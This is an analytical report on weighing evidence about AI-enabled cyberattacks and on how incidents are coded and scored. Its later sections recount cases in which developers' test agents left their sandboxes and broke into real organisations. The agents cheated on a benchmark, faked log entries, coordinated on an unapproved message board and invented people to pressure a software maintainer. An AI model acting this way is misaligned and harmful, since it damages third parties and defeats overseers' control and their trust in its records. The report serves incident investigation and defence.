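The DeepSeek case is unusually close to a real comparison because the same person attacked both with autonomous AI and manually. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the autonomous attacks failed at authentication barriers, while the manual ones ran commands on victims' systems and extracted data. Taken at face value, the AI's uplift in success was zero or negative. But the manual attacks may have been aimed at easier targets, and one attacker is a tiny sample. According to the entry's machine-written summary, the AI-driven attacks also enabled data theft, which contradicts the explanation beneath it. An analyst would need to consult the original investigation before using the case.

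Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking hacker used commercial AI services to breach more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks. TechBriefly (2026) describes the hacker as a person of limited skill working at a scale that would once have taken a larger and more capable team. But a competent programmer with an ordinary script could also breach about 17 firewalls a day, so the case for AI uplift depends on the hacker's lack of skill. Good evidence of that would be a transcript in which the hacker couldn't fix a broken step without the model, or a target the hacker abandoned as soon as the model's suggestions stopped working.

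A gain in skill doesn't always lead to harm. In the zero-day case from May 2026, the criminals had a working exploit and planned a mass attack with it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that their own errors in using it probably interfered, and that Google told the software's makers, who issued a patch. If AI found the flaw, it may have given the criminals something they couldn't have produced alone, but they still seem to have gained nothing from it.

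The number of exploits published is a poor measure of attackers' success. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that most didn't work and that they were probably AI-generated. Counting them would have greatly overstated what attackers could do.

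### GTG-1002: strong evidence of use, little on uplift

In November 2025 Anthropic reported GTG-1002 as an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Guru and colleagues added detail in June 2026 and gave the campaign the highest possible score on their risk scale. The operators had connected open-source security-testing tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude mapped internet-facing services, got in through a flaw in a web server, collected credentials and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It decided what to examine next without waiting for a person. It also gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, but a person directed the final download.

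The evidence is provider telemetry, and it is about as strong as telemetry can be because Claude ran the commands itself. There is little reason to doubt that Claude took part or that it handled most stages of the intrusion that Guru and colleagues describe. But they seem to describe only one victim's network, and the campaign had about thirty targets, so Claude may have done less at some of the others.

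The best-known figure is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues say that 80–90% of the effort was automated, whereas OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) applies the same percentage to "tactical hacking tasks". These could be very different quantities. An agent can issue hundreds of routine commands in the time a person takes to make one decision, so its share of commands will look higher than its share of working hours or important choices. An outsider would need to know what Anthropic counted to check the figure.

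Some people doubted early on that the campaign was autonomous. It "still required a ton of human work", according to one headline in the AI Incident Database's list of press coverage. Guru and colleagues' later account supports this doubt only in part. They describe the campaign as "human intent, AI execution", meaning that people set the strategy and kept control of the extraction while Claude did the operational work in between. People also had to build the software that let Claude chain the stages together. Both sides could accept this and still disagree about the word "autonomous", since one judges by who did most of the steps and the other by how much work people had to put in.

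Whether Claude made a difference is much less certain. A state-sponsored group probably has people who can break into networks by hand, and the tools it connected to Claude were free to anyone, so the uplift in skill may have been small. A gain in speed or scale is more plausible, because a few operators could use Claude to pursue many targets at once. Testing this would require data on how many people worked on the group's earlier campaigns, how many targets they reached and how often they got in. Anthropic's records don't include this data because they begin when the group started using Claude. Telemetry can support the separate claim that the group is linked to the Chinese state, for instance through the choice of targets, but it rarely establishes who is paying the operators.

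### Google's automated attack: what "first" covers

The claim that attackers have carried out a fully automated attack comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. It concerns exploit_agent, a system that combines several AI agents with commercial and locally run models. When the maker of a popular web application releases a patch, the system compares the old and new code, identifies the flaw the patch fixes, writes an exploit and launches it against sites that may not have updated yet.

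People have described the attack in different terms. In Otto's account, Google's analysts believe it was the first that AI ran with no human involved at any stage. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google and one of the report's writers, was more careful in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). She called it "the first example that we identified" of attackers using language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology who was not part of the investigation, described a system "set up" to go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in".

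These claims need different evidence. The investigators had found a staging server, where attackers prepare their tools, which its owner had left exposed. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the server held the framework, data stolen from victims, and scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a server through its website. A comment in a configuration file said the access keys for the AI models were for an exploit_agent "pilot".

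This is very good evidence that someone built an automated system and connected it to real models. The stolen data also show that the operator broke into real organisations. It is less clear that the automated system carried out the break-ins, because the same server held scripts that a person could have run by hand. The word "pilot" suggests a trial, and the operator may have used older methods alongside the system. Otto and Markovic don't mention any records that match a particular exploit from the system to a particular victim's stolen files. Such records would tie the system to a break-in, and Google may well have them.

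Autonomy after the break-in is also uncertain. Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers could "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which covers only the stages up to the break-in. Scripts for later stages were on the server, but their presence doesn't establish who or what started them. A person also evidently built or installed the system, supplied the keys and took an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, so "no human in the loop" could describe each attack but not the whole operation.

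Google's claim of a "first" holds only on a narrow definition. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had already broken into real systems during tests, without being asked to, so the claim must be about attackers. Even among attacks, Miessler's ledger lists 25 that AI ran on its own. In August 2026 attackers used language models against customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software, and hit hundreds of organisations. Google presumably doesn't count that campaign because the attackers used known vulnerabilities, whereas exploit_agent had to work out the flaw itself.

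The evidence about the operator's identity is weak. Comments in Russian suggest that a Russian speaker wrote or ran the software, but people copy code across borders, and Google did not name a group or state.

The most plausible uplift here is speed. Experts compared patched and unpatched code to find flaws long before language models existed, but each patch takes a specialist's time. Costello expects automation to give organisations less time to respond, and to lower the cost of work for which smaller gangs once needed a specialist. To measure this uplift, an analyst would want to know how long after each patch the system produced its first working exploit, and what share of its exploits worked. Without the success rate, it is hard to tell an efficient attacker from one that produces mostly broken exploits.

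### Microsoft's internet-provider case: an AI tool and an unknown operator

In December 2026, Maniath and Jasmin of Microsoft published *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, which describes an intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) quotes Microsoft's findings at length. The intruder got in through a custom web application and was querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. Within 13 minutes the intruder had put web shells on three more servers. When the captured machines couldn't connect directly outside the network, the intruder took only minutes to set up a relay through another machine inside it.

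Two kinds of evidence point to AI. The captured machines were communicating with an address that hosted a console for CyberStrikeAI, one of the agent frameworks the Swiss cyber agency had warned about. The intruder also kept changing accounts, tools and routes after failures, rewrote a faulty program and worked on several tasks in parallel. An ordinary script wouldn't do this, and a lone person would struggle to do it at that pace.

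Microsoft acknowledges that the console doesn't show "how work was divided between the operator and AI capabilities". This is a serious limitation because a person could use some of CyberStrikeAI's functions without a model, including the functions for managing web shells and controlling captured machines that ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) notes. The console is therefore strong evidence that the attacker had access to AI, and the adaptation is moderately strong evidence that the attacker used it. Microsoft concludes that AI sped up the cycle of trying, failing and correcting, but doesn't call the attack fully autonomous.

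If analysts take an intruder's quick recovery from failure as a sign of AI, it would be circular to then cite the same case as proof that AI makes attackers recover quickly. The console helps because it ties the intruder to an AI tool independently of how the intruder behaved. Microsoft has no such evidence for seven further intrusions, whose victims included a national rail operator, a government organisation and a university. They resemble the first case in how the intruder named tasks, the style of the commands and the tempo. Microsoft doesn't attribute them to one operator, campaign or tool, and an analyst should grade them lower.

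The attack may also have taken longer than seven minutes, which is the time from the first recovered command. Earlier commands may be missing from the logs, or the attacker may have studied the application beforehand. Microsoft called the techniques "largely familiar", so any uplift probably lay in speed more than in skill. A fair estimate of that uplift would require a comparison with similar intrusions by people without AI. The seven other cases can't provide one because Microsoft suspects AI was used in those too.

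The CyberStrikeAI console's records would settle most of this. They could show which commands an agent chose and which a person typed, and they might identify the model. Probably no one will ever see them, because the attacker has since replaced the console with a modified copy of ARTEX, another agent framework.

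## Classifying and scoring incidents

After verifying a case, analysts code it by replacing the description of the attack with standard labels. A risk assessment needs at least six: attacker, target, attack stage, technique, autonomy level and harm.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, GTG-20006, that had automated much of its work with Claude. At a government technology authority in North Africa, the group stole credentials for a VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect from outside. It used them to take over the central account server and copy its data. An analyst might code the intrusion like this.

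| Field | Code | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Espionage group, probably linked to the Russian state | Inference from an operator's language, the group's methods and its choice of targets |
| Target | Government technology authority, North Africa | Firm, though the name is not public |
| Attack stages | Initial access, credential access, exfiltration; probably lateral movement | The route from the VPN appliance to the server is a guess |
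| Techniques | T1078 (valid accounts), T1003 (credential dumping) | T1078 is clear and T1003 is a fair reading; how the data left is not public, so exfiltration gets no technique |
| Autonomy level | Semi-autonomous | Weak, because Anthropic describes the AI's role across the group's intrusions, not in this one |
| Harm | More than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies stolen | Anthropic's figures |

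Even when the facts are clear, the person classifying an incident has to decide whose actions to record. The victim wants to know every technique used in the attack, but the model's developer wants to know only which ones the AI carried out or helped with. A record that doesn't separate these from the attacker's own work will overstate the model's part.

Coders also have to agree on how to count victims. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective, who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. One coder could record a single victim, the provider, while another could include the customers and record about 200.

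### The 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues coded techniques on a much larger scale. They started with accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and kept the 832 with enough detail to identify techniques. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to version 18 of the technique catalogue. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

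Each of the 13,873 observations is probably one technique recorded once for one account, rather than a separate hostile act, because accounts average 16.7 observations and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. If so, someone who asked Claude for one piece of malware and someone who asked for fifty would each add one observation.

An observation may also record only a request. Someone whose account was coded for lateral movement used Claude for that purpose, but the label alone doesn't establish that they reached a second machine.

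### How ARiES works

The study gives every account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which is a simple sum:

ARiES = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

The threat part covers how clear the user's intent is, how technically sophisticated they are, what threat intelligence suggests about them, and what they do to avoid detection. Claude grades sophistication from the user's prompts and tools, considering how much expertise the work requires, how skilled the user seems, whether the tools are custom-made or off the shelf, and how deep the capability goes.

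Vulnerability here refers to the model rather than the victim, and covers how far the model can enable the harm the user asked for and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and the API, through which other programs call the model, score highest because they can automate actions. The impact part combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

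Guru and colleagues give the maximum score for each part but not for the factors within it, so an outsider cannot reproduce the scores. The account below and the maximums for its individual factors are invented.

A user asks a coding agent for a program that steals saved browser passwords, then for changes that hide it from antivirus software. Two days later, the user pastes in output from a company's machine and asks the agent to list the machine's accounts and connect to a second server. The agent does both. The user's email address has appeared on a criminal forum, and the user opened this account after an earlier ban. There is no sign that any data left the company.

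| Part | Factor | Invented points | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Intent | 9 of 10 | The user is attacking a company without permission |
| Threat | Sophistication | 4 of 10 | Ordinary tools; the user cannot fix errors alone |
| Threat | Threat intelligence | 3 of 8 | Seen on a forum, but no link to a known group |
| Threat | Evasion | 5 of 7 | New account after a ban |
| Vulnerability | Model's ability to enable the harm | 17 of 25 | The malware worked and the agent reached the second server |
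| Vulnerability | Interface | 9 of 10 | Coding agent |
| Impact | Classifier scores | 8 of 15 | Several serious flags |
| Impact | Investigators' assessment | 5 of 15 | Real intrusion, no known theft |
| **Total** | | **60 of 100** | 21 + 26 + 13 |

If Anthropic had banned this user before the break-in and impact had scored zero, the total would still have been 47, almost exactly the average in the study.

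Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so if any of them is zero, the risk is zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to identify the users and techniques that deserve defenders' attention, including someone with working malware but no known victim. They accept that the resulting scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The scores don't measure harm either, since an account with no impact could score 70. A developer therefore can't treat an average ARiES score as an estimate of expected damage.

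### What the accounts were doing

Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, with 560 (67.3%) seeking help to develop malware, 64.7% to disguise files or code, and 54.9% to disable or bypass security tools. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Those 54 scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and Guru and colleagues found no other technique that distinguished high-risk accounts so clearly.

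Some of the study's percentages are shares of accounts and others are shares of observations, and the two are easy to confuse. Lateral movement appears in 6.5% of accounts but makes up 0.7% of observations. Defense evasion, which MITRE has since split into two tactics, appears in 84.4% of accounts. Comparing the 84.4% with the 0.7% would make defense evasion seem about 120 times as common as lateral movement, when it appears in 13 times as many accounts.

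A tactic's share of observations also depends on how many techniques the catalogue lists under it, because coders can record more labels for a tactic with more techniques. The study's data included 32 defense evasion techniques, for example. Shares of accounts are therefore safer to use for most purposes.

The numbers for later stages may be small partly because provider telemetry doesn't record what attackers go on to do without Claude.

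The share of accounts that the study scored at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Most of the increase was a shift from low to medium risk. Medium-risk accounts were a majority in the second period, so the high and critical tiers together accounted for at most about 6%.

Users' requests also changed, with account discovery (finding valid accounts inside a compromised network) rising by 8.9% and phishing falling by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues don't say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If they are relative, the shift is slight, since an 8.9% rise would take 100 cases to about 109.

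The study also tested two common ways of judging how dangerous an attacker is: technical sophistication and the number of techniques used. Sophistication is part of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before testing the correlation. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, which means it could account for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score and could account for about 7%.

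The number of techniques a user employed was a weak indicator of skill. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributes this small gap to AI doing technical work that users once had to do themselves. This is plausible, but the study has no comparable sample of attackers from before AI, so it can't show that the gap used to be wider.

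### How far to trust the scores

An account entered the sample only if Anthropic noticed it, banned it and knew enough about what it had done. The 67% figure for malware therefore describes only those accounts, not all the accounts Anthropic banned or attackers in general. Guru and colleagues also use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, so a gang with five accounts may count five times.

Selection can also distort correlations. If Anthropic mostly investigates accounts that look either very skilled or very dangerous, accounts that are neither would mostly be missing from the sample. Skill and danger would then seem less closely related than they are among all malicious users, so the correlation of 0.28 may understate how much skill matters.

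The same problem may explain an odd result about interfaces. ARiES gives extra points for coding agents, yet people who used only the chat interface had risk profiles statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used only coding agents or the API. Perhaps the extra points are few, or perhaps a chat account has to look worse in other ways before anyone investigates it.

Attackers may have become more dangerous as the figure rose from 33% to 56%, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. Stronger models could also have raised the figure. The vulnerability part measures what the model can do for the user, and Anthropic released stronger models during the year, so the same request could have scored higher in early 2026 than in spring 2025. That would be a real rise in risk, but without any change in the attackers.

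The size of the jump also depends on where the line between low and medium falls. A third of accounts were above the line in one half and just over 50% in the other, so the line is probably near the middle of the distribution, where a small change in scores can move many accounts across it. The average score for each half would measure the change better.

Claude may also misjudge a user's sophistication. If Claude wrote the user's tools, it may credit the user with its own skill, and an expert who types short, lazy requests may look like a beginner. To check how much sophistication affects the ranking, Guru and colleagues removed it from the score and ranked the accounts again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the old one, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. Errors in grading sophistication therefore can't have changed the ranking much. But the test doesn't show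 that the ranking is right, because two sums that share most of their parts will agree closely whatever they measure.

The finding about lateral movement is partly circular. Investigators judge impact, and they will naturally rate somebody inside a company's network as more serious than somebody writing malware at home, so some of the ten-point gap follows from how the score works. Guru and colleagues corrected for this kind of overlap when they tested sophistication, but they report no such correction for lateral movement. Some of the more detailed results also rest on very few cases. Fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for remote services such as SSH (a standard way to log in to another machine), yet the study lists this technique among those three to five times as common in the highest-risk group.

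Guru and colleagues report no outside check of the scores. As a first step, two analysts could separately code the same sample of accounts and publish how often they agreed, ideally with one analyst from outside Anthropic. Anthropic could also rescore the accounts from the first half as if their users had had access to the later models, to separate changes in the users from changes in Claude. The hardest test would be whether high-scoring accounts did more damage to victims than low-scoring ones. Until somebody does this work, the coding of what users asked for is better evidence than the scores based on it.

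### GTG-1002 and the gaps in the catalogue

The GTG-1002 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 with only 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable range, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration set the campaign apart, meaning the way Claude and the software around it linked the stages of the attack.

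They are right that the number of techniques can't explain the score, but orchestration may not explain all of it either. To reach 100, the group must also have received full marks on all three parts of the score: sophistication, intent and impact. It had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, which few of the other accounts can have done. ARiES as published has no separate factor for orchestration, and since 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, the choice of interface hardly distinguishes this one. Scores are also capped at 100, so a worse campaign could not score higher.

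Coders can disagree even about which techniques a well-documented campaign involved. MITRE's catalogue entry for GTG-1002, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, whereas Anthropic counted 30. At least three of the 26 describe preparation by people, such as obtaining hacking tools and getting access to Claude, so they should not count as things the AI did.

MITRE's description mentions lateral movement, but its list includes none of the techniques that the catalogue files under that tactic. Guru and colleagues recorded two, SSH and the exploitation of remote services. Lateral movement was the study's best marker of a high-risk attacker, so an analyst who searched MITRE's list for it would miss the study's highest-scoring attacker. The lists may differ because MITRE presumably worked from published accounts, while Anthropic had the telemetry.

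Better coding would not fill every gap, because the catalogue lists what attackers do but not who decided to do it. For example, GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, rewrote any that had been caught, and repeated this until nothing was detected. A coder can record that the group disguised its files (T1027), but a criminal who rewrote a program by hand once a month would get the same code. A new detection rule might stop that criminal for weeks but GTG-20006 only briefly.

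All 13,873 observations in the study fitted the existing catalogue, but this is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete, because the method consisted of matching activity to the catalogue's techniques. Guru and colleagues found no codes for an agent that runs a whole attack chain, changes direction in real time or acts without human intervention. They want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing tactics, and said in June 2026 that they were discussing this with MITRE.

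MITRE added AI-related techniques in October, and its entry for GTG-1002 has codes for the attackers obtaining AI and using it to generate content, but none for Claude choosing its own next step. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a separate catalogue for AI, but it covers attacks on AI systems. The test scenarios in MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026), for example, involve tricking an organisation's chatbot with planted instructions.

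A reasonable argument for leaving autonomy out of the catalogue is that defenders use the catalogue to describe behaviour they can observe. Investigators would often have to guess at autonomy, because a victim's logs seldom show whether a person or an agent chose a command. Analysts can instead record autonomy in a separate field for each stage, noting who chose the action, who carried it out and whether a person approved it. For GTG-1002, that field would show that Claude chose and carried out actions during internal discovery and that a person directed the final download, a difference that a single label for the whole campaign would hide.

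### Verizon's breach report

Part of the same data appears in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents. Verizon collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. This edition covers more than 31,000 incidents that took place between November 2024 and October 2025. Over 22,000 of them were confirmed breaches, in which an unauthorised party is known to have obtained data.

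Verizon codes incidents with its own scheme, VERIS, which records the actor, the action, the asset affected and the effect on it. Published mappings link VERIS to MITRE's catalogue, so analysts can translate between the two. In VERIS, "misuse" is a type of action in which, typically, insiders abuse their access. It does not refer to the misuse of an AI model.

Verizon's section on AI used 11 months of Anthropic's data, which Guru and colleagues later extended to 12. *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst* (jcmunera, 2026) reports that Verizon's dataset covered 793 attackers. Verizon reports a median of 15 techniques per attacker and Anthropic reports 16, but this isn't independent confirmation because the two datasets must share most of their accounts.

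Verizon also measured novelty by counting the known malware programs that already did what attackers were asking AI to help build. The median was 55. Less than 2.5% of AI-assisted malware observations involved techniques with at most one known example. News Times' *AI related data breaches surging Verizon report says* (2026) quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI's main impact "is currently operational", in that it automates and scales techniques "defenders already know how to detect". Verizon added that this assessment might already be obsolete.

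The figures support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They show that attackers mostly wanted help with familiar methods. But new code can carry out an old technique and still get past a detector that looks for the old code, as GTG-20006's malware was designed to do. The measure also doesn't capture gains in speed or in the number of victims, which are how "operational" help would cause harm.

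News coverage of the report made a worse mistake than confusing accounts with observations, because it attributed all vulnerability exploitation to AI. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability, a figure that includes attacks with and without AI. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) says in its headline that AI helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches, and ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) has a similar headline. The breach data come from victims and their investigators, while the AI data come from accounts that Anthropic banned. Nobody has matched the two, so the report can't be used to estimate what share of breaches involved AI.

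### The OECD's common framework

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) present an OECD framework designed to let governments exchange reports about AI incidents of every kind, from biased hiring software to cyberattacks. They gathered 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its news monitor, its portal for product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. They kept a criterion if at least three of the four sources used it, or if it added an essential detail. This left 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory.

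| | Technique catalogue with ARiES | VERIS | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one record describes | A malicious account | A security incident | An AI incident or hazard of any kind |
| Attack techniques | Detailed | Broad, with mappings to the catalogue | No dimension for them |
| AI's autonomy | No separate field | Not one of the four main components | Among the details of the system's task |
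| Harm | Part of a score | Effect on data and systems | Severity, type and impact, including who was affected |

The OECD's 88 candidate criteria included 17 on harm and 15 on the AI model, as well as the system's level of autonomy, so they cover several things that a list of techniques leaves out. They are much weaker on how an attack unfolded. The selection rule made this almost inevitable, because none of the four sources specialises in cyberattacks and a criterion such as "attack stage" would rarely appear in three of them. Under the OECD's framework alone, a phishing campaign and a break-in run by an AI agent could look much the same if they exposed the same records.

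A developer that wants to turn an incident into a test will therefore get little from an OECD report unless somebody adds the technique codes. Those codes don't help a government compare cyberattacks with other harms from AI, because they don't apply to incidents such as a biased hiring tool. A national agency could reasonably use the OECD's criteria for every AI incident and, for cyberattacks, also record the stages, the techniques and the AI's autonomy at each stage.

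## Investigating incidents caused by a developer's own models

When a model attacks someone during its developer's own tests, the developer holds most of the evidence. It has the transcripts, which include the model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it acts), and it can usually run the same model again. The developer also has a lot to lose from the findings, so outsiders need some way to check them.

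A full investigation has seven steps. The developer stops the run, preserves the records, notifies those affected, searches past runs for similar cases, looks for the causes, publishes its findings, and corrects both the faults and any errors in its account of the incident. The first three are urgent. If the developer waits to understand the cause before warning a victim, any stolen passwords remain usable in the meantime.

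### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks based on real software flaws. The models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the main intrusion to 11–13 July. Agents, copies of a model that each work on a task, ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets on Hugging Face's live platform and downloaded four private code repositories.

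Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes the notice, which attributed the attack to an autonomous agent framework running on an unknown model. Hugging Face had also informed the police. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Hugging Face ran itself. Anyone who may have to investigate such an attack should arrange access to a suitable model beforehand.

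OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's security staff to the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same storage account and an OpenAI hostname in its own investigation.

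That match is strong evidence because the two companies collected their information separately. It also counts against the theory that OpenAI staged the incident to advertise its models because, as Willison points out, Hugging Face would have had to be part of the conspiracy.

| Date (2026) | Event | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
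| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | An AI agent did it, using an unknown model |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release" model |
| 28 July | OpenAI updates its disclosure | The second model was a prototype for internal use only; agents had also used four accounts on four other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI speaks at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved |
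| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports | About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack |

OpenAI (2026) published its first account one day after finding the link, so it was bound to be incomplete. Its use of "pre-release" suggested that the main attacking model was about to be released, which OpenAI corrected a week later. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date.

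The figure of 700 agents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company accepted METR's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The newspaper contrasted the figure with the "one or two agents" people had previously assumed. Those people may have confused agents with models, because OpenAI had named two models in July. But hundreds of agents can run on one model, and Hugging Face's first notice had already described a swarm.

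The known scale also depended on which records the investigators received. METR first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents that read the message board and declined to join in. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts (some duplicating the first set) from agents that had used the main board at all. METR says it significantly revised its report after each new batch.

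The explanation of the motive also changed. In July OpenAI said the models had broken in to get the test solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. A developer that relied on the July account might have concentrated on hiding the answers better, which would have done little about the main motive.

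### Stopping the run, preserving records and notifying victims

According to OpenAI's timeline, the alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, and the first steps to stop the runs came at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets a stricter rule for the most severe alerts, under which responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule makes sense when a pause loses a few hours of computing and a delay may compromise someone else's data. OpenAI also concedes that some signs, which one of its teams had noticed as early as late May, should have prompted an earlier response.

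The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, stopped its own incident faster. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an alert on the morning of 28 July about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The agents didn't have to escape to reach the internet, because AISI had deliberately given them access.

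The speeds aren't directly comparable, because AISI had to stop 122 runs of one challenge, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. But the AISI case shows that an organisation can stop its runs before it investigates.

Cleaning up can destroy evidence, so investigators need to copy whatever the model left on outside services before deleting it. If the material is public, they need to do both quickly. They also have to consider whether the model changed the records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked entries, which showed a different command from the one that ran. The fakes it found were small and obvious tests of the faking method. There is slightly more doubt about the copy of the message board, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that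 the agents altered the messages but can't rule it out. A developer can avoid this doubt by sending logs, as they are written, to a system that the model cannot reach.

METR tested how complete its records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that its records captured only slightly over 90% of that activity because many transcripts were missing small parts. This check takes little effort, and any investigator can repeat it.

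A developer may have to notify several kinds of victim. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, and it also told the maker of the software in which its agents had found new flaws and the services whose users' accounts they had entered. AISI contacted GitHub, the code-hosting site where much of the activity took place, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left and to warn the users they had approached. (Whether the law required any of these notices is a separate question.)

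### Searching past runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own records. Anthropic began the search on Thursday 23 July, halted all its cyber evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next day. On Monday 27 July it notified the affected organisations, except one that it had still not reached when it published its report on 30 July. The other two had not noticed the incidents, even though the earliest dated from April, and might never have found out without the search.

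The three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. In all of them, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise and its instructions wrongly said that it had no internet access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
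- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further in.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

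The search missed a fourth incident. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic explains that it had scanned only the transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found others in which Claude had internet access, including one of a January 2026 attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search was weak because Anthropic chose the transcripts based on its beliefs about internet access, and a mistaken belief about internet access had caused the incidents.

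Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for traces of internet use, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the search works, but it is weak because the people who designed the search already knew what those cases looked like.

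All four intrusions by Anthropic's models happened in tests built by one outside firm, Irregular, which also works for other AI developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its customers' later disclosures concern the same issue and are not materially separate incidents. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real domain, and models from several customers then attacked that domain.

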